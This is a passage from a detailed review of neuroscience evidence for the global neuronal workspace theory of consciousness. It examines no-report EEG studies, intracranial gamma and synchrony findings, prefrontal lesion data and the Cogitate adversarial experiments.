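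Human recordings have so far been less decisive. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* reports that, in recordings from electrodes inside patients' brains, prefrontal activity began to differ between seen and unseen patterns at about 230 ms. That is early for a decision, but the researchers sorted the trials by whether patients had been aware of the pattern, so the reporting confound remains. Kronemer et al. (2022) avoided overt reports by inferring awareness from eye measurements. They found that activity in large networks in the cortex and below it tracked awareness without a report, while the late positive wave depended on whether the stimulus was relevant to the task.

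Workspace theorists can therefore give up the P3b as a signature of conscious access and keep ignition. Sergent and colleagues propose that perception without a task uses a "global playground", a network that shares and holds information for a few hundred milliseconds without serving a particular goal. A task adds decision processes, which turn the playground into a full workspace. In their estimates of where the activity arose, the lower frontal cortex remained active without a task, while an area involved in planning movement did not. They caution that the apparent frontal activity could have come from the nearby temporal lobe.

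Dehaene and Changeux had explained the P3b as a direct result of ignition. If ignition can occur without a P3b, as this version allows, they need a different explanation of how ignition affects the voltage at the scalp. The playground idea is also weaker than the original theory, because information that a few areas share is not yet available for every kind of report and decision.

A 2026 experiment did find late positive activity for a stimulus that was irrelevant to the task. In *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness*, 85 people counted moving rectangles while lines in the background sometimes formed a face. Participants noticed nothing, only lines, or a face, depending on what the experimenters had told them. Those who saw the face showed additional positive activity over parietal scalp between about 350 and 600 ms, while those who saw only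 lines did not. However, the groups did not differ significantly at the Pz electrode, where the P3b is usually largest.

Late activity may thus accompany only some conscious percepts, which is a problem for a signature that should accompany all of them. But the effects only narrowly reached statistical significance, and people may think about a face or react to it emotionally even when it is irrelevant to the task.

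### Whether an earlier wave does better

The VAN persists much better than the P3b when the task is removed. In the inattentional blindness experiments, it appeared when people noticed the shapes, whether or not they had to judge them. In *Perceptual awareness negativity* (2021), Dembski, Koch and Pitts argued that similar early negative waves in vision, hearing and touch are better candidates for a correlate of consciousness than the P3b. Of the 53 studies that Filimonov and colleagues reviewed, 49 reported a VAN, but only seven of the studies used a no-report design.

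The VAN has its own confound, which is attention. To make people notice a shape they had missed, the experimenters drew their attention to it, so the wave could reflect attention to the shape instead of awareness of it. The studies in the review differ on whether attention affects the VAN. Ciupińska and colleagues (2024) found that attention to a place or a moment did not affect it, while Doradzińska and Bola (2024) found that it depended on both deliberate attention and attention captured by a stimulus.

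The 2024 masking study adds a further difficulty. The N170/VAN grew significantly between 17 and 33 ms, where the share of faces that participants saw rose only from 1 to 4 percent. Without a report, it stopped growing after 50 ms, although the share of seen faces in the report condition still rose from 58 to 89 percent. In that condition its pattern in the table matches that of the P1, an early sensory wave. The result went against a position that Dembski and Pitts, who co-wrote the study, had defended three years earlier. It is not conclusive, because the N170 responds to faces that people do not see and may have hidden a VAN that followed awareness more closely.

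Cohen and colleagues suggest that awareness may need both a sensory stage, which the VAN reflects, and a minimal form of access, which the fronto-central N2 reflects. They propose that the fronto-central N2 lost its pattern when people reported the faces because the P3b, a positive wave at some of the same electrodes, cancelled it out. When they divided all 40 participants by the size of the P3b, the half with the smaller P3b showed a pattern somewhat closer to the seen rates. They call this a hint because they had not planned the comparison. The no-report task itself, in which people looked for rings where the faces appeared, may instead have produced the fronto-central N2.

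Pitts and his group at Reed College have continued this work, so far mostly in conference presentations. *Curriculum Vitae* (Pitts, 2026) lists 2025 posters on bifurcation at the visual threshold without a report, and on evidence from inattentional blindness for two correlates of consciousness instead of one. The poster *Two stages of processing for visual awareness* (Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people played a video game while faces and objects occasionally appeared in the background. On a third of these trials, the game paused 500 ms after the picture appeared and asked whether the player had just seen something. The researchers trained a classifier on those trials and used it to label the rest as seen or unseen.

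Seen pictures evoked a VAN at about 220 to 270 ms and then a fronto-central N2 from about 320 to 550 ms, whether or not a question followed. The P3b appeared only when a question followed, at 800 to 1,000 ms, which is 300 to 500 ms after the question. This timing fits a response to the question much better than a response to becoming aware of the picture.

The poster's evidence for the fronto-central N2 is weaker. If the classifier used that wave to label the trials, the labelled trials would differ in it whether or not people had seen the pictures. The wave could also reflect players taking note of each picture because they knew a question might follow. In the 2026 experiment with lines and faces, participants expected no such question during the task, and there was no significant central negativity between 200 and 600 ms. The Reed results therefore leave open whether the fronto-central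 N2 is an effect of the task. Its timing is also uncertain, because the wave in the video game began after the one in the masking study had ended.

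## Gamma activity and long-range communication between brain areas

The third and fourth signatures are hard to measure from the scalp. Fast oscillations reach it only weakly, and one source in the brain can affect many electrodes, so two scalp sites may seem synchronised when both are picking up the same activity. Electrodes inside the brain largely avoid these problems. Surgeons implant them in some people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures begin. The main evidence for both signatures comes from ten such patients, whom Gaillard and colleagues tested with masked and visible words.

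### Masked and visible words

Each word appeared for 29 ms, after a row of hash signs. A row of ampersands followed the word on masked trials, and nothing followed it on visible trials. Patients classified every word as threatening or harmless, guessing if they had not seen it. Their average d′, a discrimination score that is zero for pure guessing, was 2.24 for visible words and 0.02 for masked ones. The researchers also ran both conditions with a blank in place of the word and subtracted those recordings to isolate the response to the word.

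Of the 176 recording sites, 24.4 percent responded to masked words and 68.8 percent to visible words. The gap was widest in the frontal lobe, where 6 of 19 sites responded to masked words and 18 to visible ones. Responses to masked words lasted 60 ms on average, compared with 378 ms for visible words. The two kinds of response looked alike at first, then diverged at 215 ms in the occipital lobe at the back of the brain, 275 ms in the temporal lobe and 347 ms in the frontal lobe.

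Workspace theory predicts roughly this pattern, with one exception. The theory predicts that unconscious activity fades quickly, but about a quarter of the responses to masked words were still present 600 to 700 ms after the word. Gaillard and colleagues suggest that patients prolonged the activity by straining to identify the masked words.

Power in the high-gamma band (50 to 100 Hz) rose even for words that patients could not see. Between 100 and 200 ms after the word appeared, the rise did not differ significantly between visible and invisible words. Visible words produced a larger rise from 200 to 300 ms, and only visible words produced one from 300 to 500 ms. An early rise in gamma power is therefore not evidence that someone saw the word.

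The team measured communication by comparing pairs of sites within each patient. Phase synchrony and Granger causality both increased between 300 and 500 ms for visible words, but neither increased for masked words. The table shows the study's four markers alongside the closest entries in Dehaene's 2014 list.

| Marker in the 2009 study | Masked words | Visible words | Closest entry in the book |
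|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained voltage changes after 300 ms | Mostly brief, early changes | Long-lasting changes | Amplification and ignition; P3 wave |
| High-gamma power, 300–500 ms | No rise | Strong rise | Late gamma burst |
| Beta-band phase synchrony, 300–500 ms | No rise | Rise | Synchronised exchange |
| Granger causality, 300–500 ms | No rise | Rise | Synchronised exchange |

Gaillard and colleagues argue that the four markers are different views of a single brain state, and that the best sign of awareness is the markers appearing together at a late stage. But the markers overlap only partly. Periods with larger voltage changes also had more high-gamma power, but for visible words one measure accounted for just 15 percent of the variation in the other.

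### Why the synchrony was in the beta band

Simulations of the workspace had linked conscious access to synchrony at around 40 Hz, in the gamma range. In the patients, synchrony rose in the beta band while power in that band fell. The team detected no increase in synchrony in the high-gamma band, although power rose there, so "gamma synchrony" is an inaccurate description of this result.

Gaillard and colleagues favour an explanation based on conduction delays. A signal takes about 5 to 15 ms to cross a large distance in the cortex. This delay can take up much of a gamma cycle, which lasts only 10 to 30 ms, but it takes up less of a beta cycle, which lasts 30 to 80 ms. On this account, nearby neurons synchronise in the gamma band and distant areas in the beta band.

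The theory's simulations had not predicted the beta result, but Gross and colleagues had earlier used MEG during the attentional blink and found that beta synchrony between frontal and parietal sites changed with whether people saw the target. Gaillard and colleagues describe their analysis of oscillations as exploratory because the theory had not specified a frequency band, which also makes the fourth signature harder to refute.

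### How much the recordings can show

Removing the mask changed what was on the screen as well as what patients saw. The subtraction removes the response to the mask but can't restore the visual processing that the mask disrupted, so some of the difference between conditions may reflect a clearer image. Gaillard's team also couldn't compare seen and unseen trials within a condition, as Del Cul's team could with trials of the same delay, because patients saw essentially all the words in one condition and none in the other. The patients also had a meaningful word to classify only when they had seen it.

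The statistics make the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers treated each pair of sites as a separate observation, which gave 1,283 observations of synchrony from 147 usable sites. The average site belonged to about 17 pairs, and all the pairs came from ten brains. The p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ for the rise in beta synchrony is therefore weak evidence that the same rise would occur in other people.

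Electrode coverage was also poor in the frontal areas, which matter most for testing the theory. All 19 frontal sites came from two patients, and none was in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Few patients had electrodes in both frontal and posterior areas, so the team could not test whether these areas synchronise during conscious perception. They instead examined 72 pairs of sites, with one site in each hemisphere. Beta synchrony in these pairs rose for visible words (p = 0.015, uncorrected) and fell for masked ones. This supports long-distance communication between the hemispheres, but not specifically with the prefrontal cortex.

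The evidence for two-way exchange is weaker still. The main Granger test averaged the two directions for each pair, so influence in one direction alone could have raised the score. A separate test found slightly more influence from back to front than from front to back (p = 0.039), but did not correct for testing three time windows. For masked words, influence ran mainly from front to back between 200 and 300 ms. Nobody had predicted this, and the authors attribute it to patients' efforts to see the word.

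Granger causality measures only how much activity in one area helps to predict activity in another. A shared input can produce high values in both directions, so such values would not prove that the two areas communicate. High values are also not sufficient for consciousness, since measures of this kind can increase during propofol anaesthesia and generalised seizures.

### Evidence from prefrontal damage

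Brain damage provides a more direct test of whether an area contributes to perception. In *Causal role of prefrontal cortex in the threshold for access to consciousness*, Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) measured masking thresholds in patients with prefrontal lesions. The patients needed a longer delay before the mask than healthy people did, especially if the damage was at the front of the left prefrontal cortex. Cueing them where or when to attend did not remove the difference.

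The damage affected what patients said they saw more than how well they identified the stimulus. On trials with the same reported visibility, their accuracy was essentially normal. In *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, a lecture from the 2025–26 course, Dehaene infers that the lesions specifically impaired awareness and left the unconscious routes for processing a digit intact. Alternatively, the patients may have become more cautious about saying "seen", though caution alone would not explain why their accuracy also fell overall.

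This study supports a causal role for the prefrontal cortex in a way that Granger causality cannot. But the 15 patients still saw digits when the delay was long enough, so the damage raised the threshold for seeing them but did not prevent it. Other tissue may have compensated, or the prefrontal cortex may help perception without being essential to it. The researchers did not measure gamma power or synchrony in these patients, so the result is stronger evidence for the theory's anatomical claims than for its proposed signatures.

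Dehaene cites some evidence about the connections themselves. Masking thresholds are raised in multiple sclerosis, where they correlate with damage to long-distance nerve fibres, and in schizophrenia, where they correlate with abnormalities in three tracts of such fibres. Both correlations fit the theory, though each illness affects the brain in many other ways.

### Gamma power without awareness, and awareness without gamma

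Interest in gamma activity as a marker of consciousness began with recordings from the visual cortex of cats. Neurons that responded to two bars moving together fired in synchrony at roughly 30 to 70 Hz. Some of the cats were under anaesthetic, which was a reason to doubt that this synchrony marked consciousness. Researchers have since found that gamma synchrony can persist or increase in early dreamless sleep, under anaesthesia and during seizures.

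Gamma oscillations also seem unnecessary for seeing. Hermes and colleagues (2015) recorded from the surface of the human visual cortex and found strong gamma oscillations when people looked at striped patterns, but not when they looked at noise patterns or natural images that were just as visible. Aru and colleagues (2012) made degraded pictures easier to recognise either by adding visual information or by showing people the originals beforehand. People recognised the pictures equally well in both cases, but gamma activity in high-level visual areas rose only when visual information was added. In the inattentional blindness experiment of Pitts et al., the late gamma activity appeared only when participants had to judge the shapes.

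These results are weaker evidence against a late rise in gamma power than against gamma oscillations in general. Hermes and colleagues studied oscillations in a narrow frequency band. Power spread across the high-gamma range often indicates that nearby neurons are firing more, whether or not they fire rhythmically. If the late burst is broadband in this way, natural images could still produce it. But then the third signature is mostly another measurement of the first, late amplification, and adds little independent evidence.

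*Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* (Lozito, Lasaponara and colleagues, 2026) compared scalp and intracranial recordings from the same ten epilepsy patients as they looked for a faint striped patch. The researchers set the patch's contrast so that each patient would see it about half the time, which avoids the physical difference between Gaillard's two conditions.

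In the 200 ms before a patch appeared, gamma power (27–40 Hz) at an electrode on the left of the forehead was higher when patients went on to miss the patch. At the back of the head, beta and gamma power was higher for seen patches from about 300 ms after onset. The meaning of higher gamma power therefore depends on where and when it occurs.

One group of sites inside the brain responded early and briefly, and another built up activity gradually. Activity in both groups differed between seen and unseen patches, at 120 to 340 ms in the first group and 230 to 490 ms in the second. The second group contributed more to predicting the difference at the scalp, which the researchers take as support for late, integrative theories. However, the scalp electrodes in that analysis were all at the front or front sides of the head, which may have favoured frontal activity. No scalp electrode covered the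 parietal area where the P3b is largest, and the researchers pooled trials from all patients as if they came from one person. The patients also reported on every patch, so the late activity could still reflect the act of reporting.

### A test with predictions fixed in advance

Most of the studies so far came from teams with a stake in the result. In the Cogitate Consortium, by contrast, supporters of rival theories agreed on predictions beforehand, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. The consortium tested workspace theory against integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself and predicts that it arises mainly at the back of the cortex. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

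The consortium tested 256 people, 120 with fMRI, 102 with MEG and 34 with electrodes inside the brain. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block they looked for two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, while pictures from the other categories were irrelevant. All the pictures were easy to see, and a separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people were conscious of the irrelevant ones.

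Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would represent what people saw. Decoders trained on intracranial recordings from this area could distinguish faces from objects with about 70 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They succeeded even when trained on irrelevant pictures and tested on relevant ones. The information lasted only about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, however long the picture stayed on the screen. In posterior areas, accuracy exceeded 95 percent, and the information lasted roughly as long as the picture.

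Decoders could identify which way a face was turned with about 95 percent accuracy using recordings of posterior areas, but not using intracranial or fMRI recordings of the prefrontal cortex. The intracranial data favoured the absence of this information by a factor of 5 to 9. With MEG, prefrontal accuracy was 35 percent, barely above the 33 percent expected by chance, and that signal may have leaked from posterior areas. The team found no prefrontal information about which particular face or object a person was seeing.

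The second prediction was that ignition should occur when a picture appears and again when it disappears, because in the theory ignition updates the workspace and then ends. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when pictures appeared, but none showed the predicted response at both moments. The same analysis found this pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. A looser, unplanned search found one prefrontal electrode that responded at both moments, but earlier than predicted.

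The third prediction, which is the closest to the fourth signature, is that sites that respond to faces synchronise briefly with the prefrontal cortex, in the beta or gamma band, when a person sees a face. The planned measure of phase synchrony showed no such effect in the intracranial data, which favoured its absence by a factor of about 3 to 5. MEG did show synchrony, but it was early, below 25 Hz, and mostly due to both areas responding to the same picture.

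An unplanned analysis gave a more favourable result. It measured whether the strength of activity in two areas rose and fell together, after removing the average response to the picture. On this measure, face and object sites were connected with the prefrontal cortex, mainly in the gamma band and at the predicted time. The fMRI data also linked a face-selective area with the lower frontal cortex, but showed no such link for objects. These findings support some form of long-distance connection, but shared changes in strength are not phase synchrony, and the result needs a new test because the analysis was unplanned.

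The failure to find phase synchrony does not directly contradict the finding of Gaillard and colleagues, who compared visible words with blanks, while the consortium compared faces with objects. If every visible picture increased synchrony with the prefrontal cortex by the same amount, comparing faces with objects would not show the increase. Workspace theory still predicts a difference, because a face-selective area should have more to broadcast when the person sees a face.

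Integrated information theory did no better with its prediction of sustained synchrony within the posterior cortex. The team found no such synchrony, although only 12 intracranial electrodes covered the earliest visual areas.

### The reply from workspace theorists

Dehaene regards the brief prefrontal activity as a success for the theory, because it occurred for irrelevant pictures and did not depend on how long the pictures lasted. He attributes the missing information about orientation and identity to the coarse resolution of the recordings, and points to monkey experiments in which individual prefrontal neurons carried detailed content. This explanation is plausible, but it means that even hundreds of electrodes in human patients cannot settle the question.

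The missing response to disappearing pictures is harder to explain. Ferrante and colleagues consider it the most serious challenge to the theory, because a person's experience clearly changes when the screen goes blank. Dehaene replies that this response was "NOT a core prediction". People may have noticed each picture briefly and then turned to other thoughts, without attending to its disappearance. The protocol published in 2023 predicted a second ignition only if people consciously detected the change, but the consortium did not measure whether they did on each trial.

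Lepauvre, Engeser, Dehaene and Melloni (2026) looked for such a measure in an experiment that Dehaene describes in the lecture. They asked people to respond to a sound played at about the time a picture appeared or disappeared. If the picture occupied the workspace, the response to the sound should be delayed. The picture's appearance did delay the response, even when the picture was not a target and required no response. Its disappearance had a very small effect, which may have come from participants' expectations.

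This fits the claim that the disappearance did not enter the workspace. But people may still have been aware of the blank screen, because someone might notice a change without it slowing another task. Concluding from the lack of a delay that they were unaware assumes that awareness requires the workspace.

### What visible pictures can and cannot test

Because every picture was visible, the consortium could test whether a proposed signal is necessary for consciousness. If people see which way a face is turned but a sufficiently sensitive recording shows no trace of this in the prefrontal cortex, then they don't need prefrontal coding of that feature to see it.

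The presence of a signal is less informative, because an unseen picture might produce it too. Dehaene makes this point about the sustained activity in posterior areas, noting that visual neurons can respond selectively even under general anaesthesia. The same objection applies to the brief prefrontal activity that Dehaene counts in the theory's favour, because masked words evoked responses at 6 of 19 frontal sites in Gaillard's experiment.

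The design also reduced the task's influence but did not eliminate it. Participants had to notice roughly what an irrelevant picture was to dismiss it, and its category was the feature that decoders could read from the prefrontal cortex. Orientation never mattered to the task. Participants did need identity to find targets, yet the team found no prefrontal trace of it, so the task does not explain the whole pattern.

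A second Cogitate experiment does compare seen with unseen stimuli, using inattention, but the consortium had not published it when Dehaene gave the lecture. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to stimulate the prefrontal cortex in macaques and silence it in mice, to test whether other areas still carry the content of what the animals see or hear.
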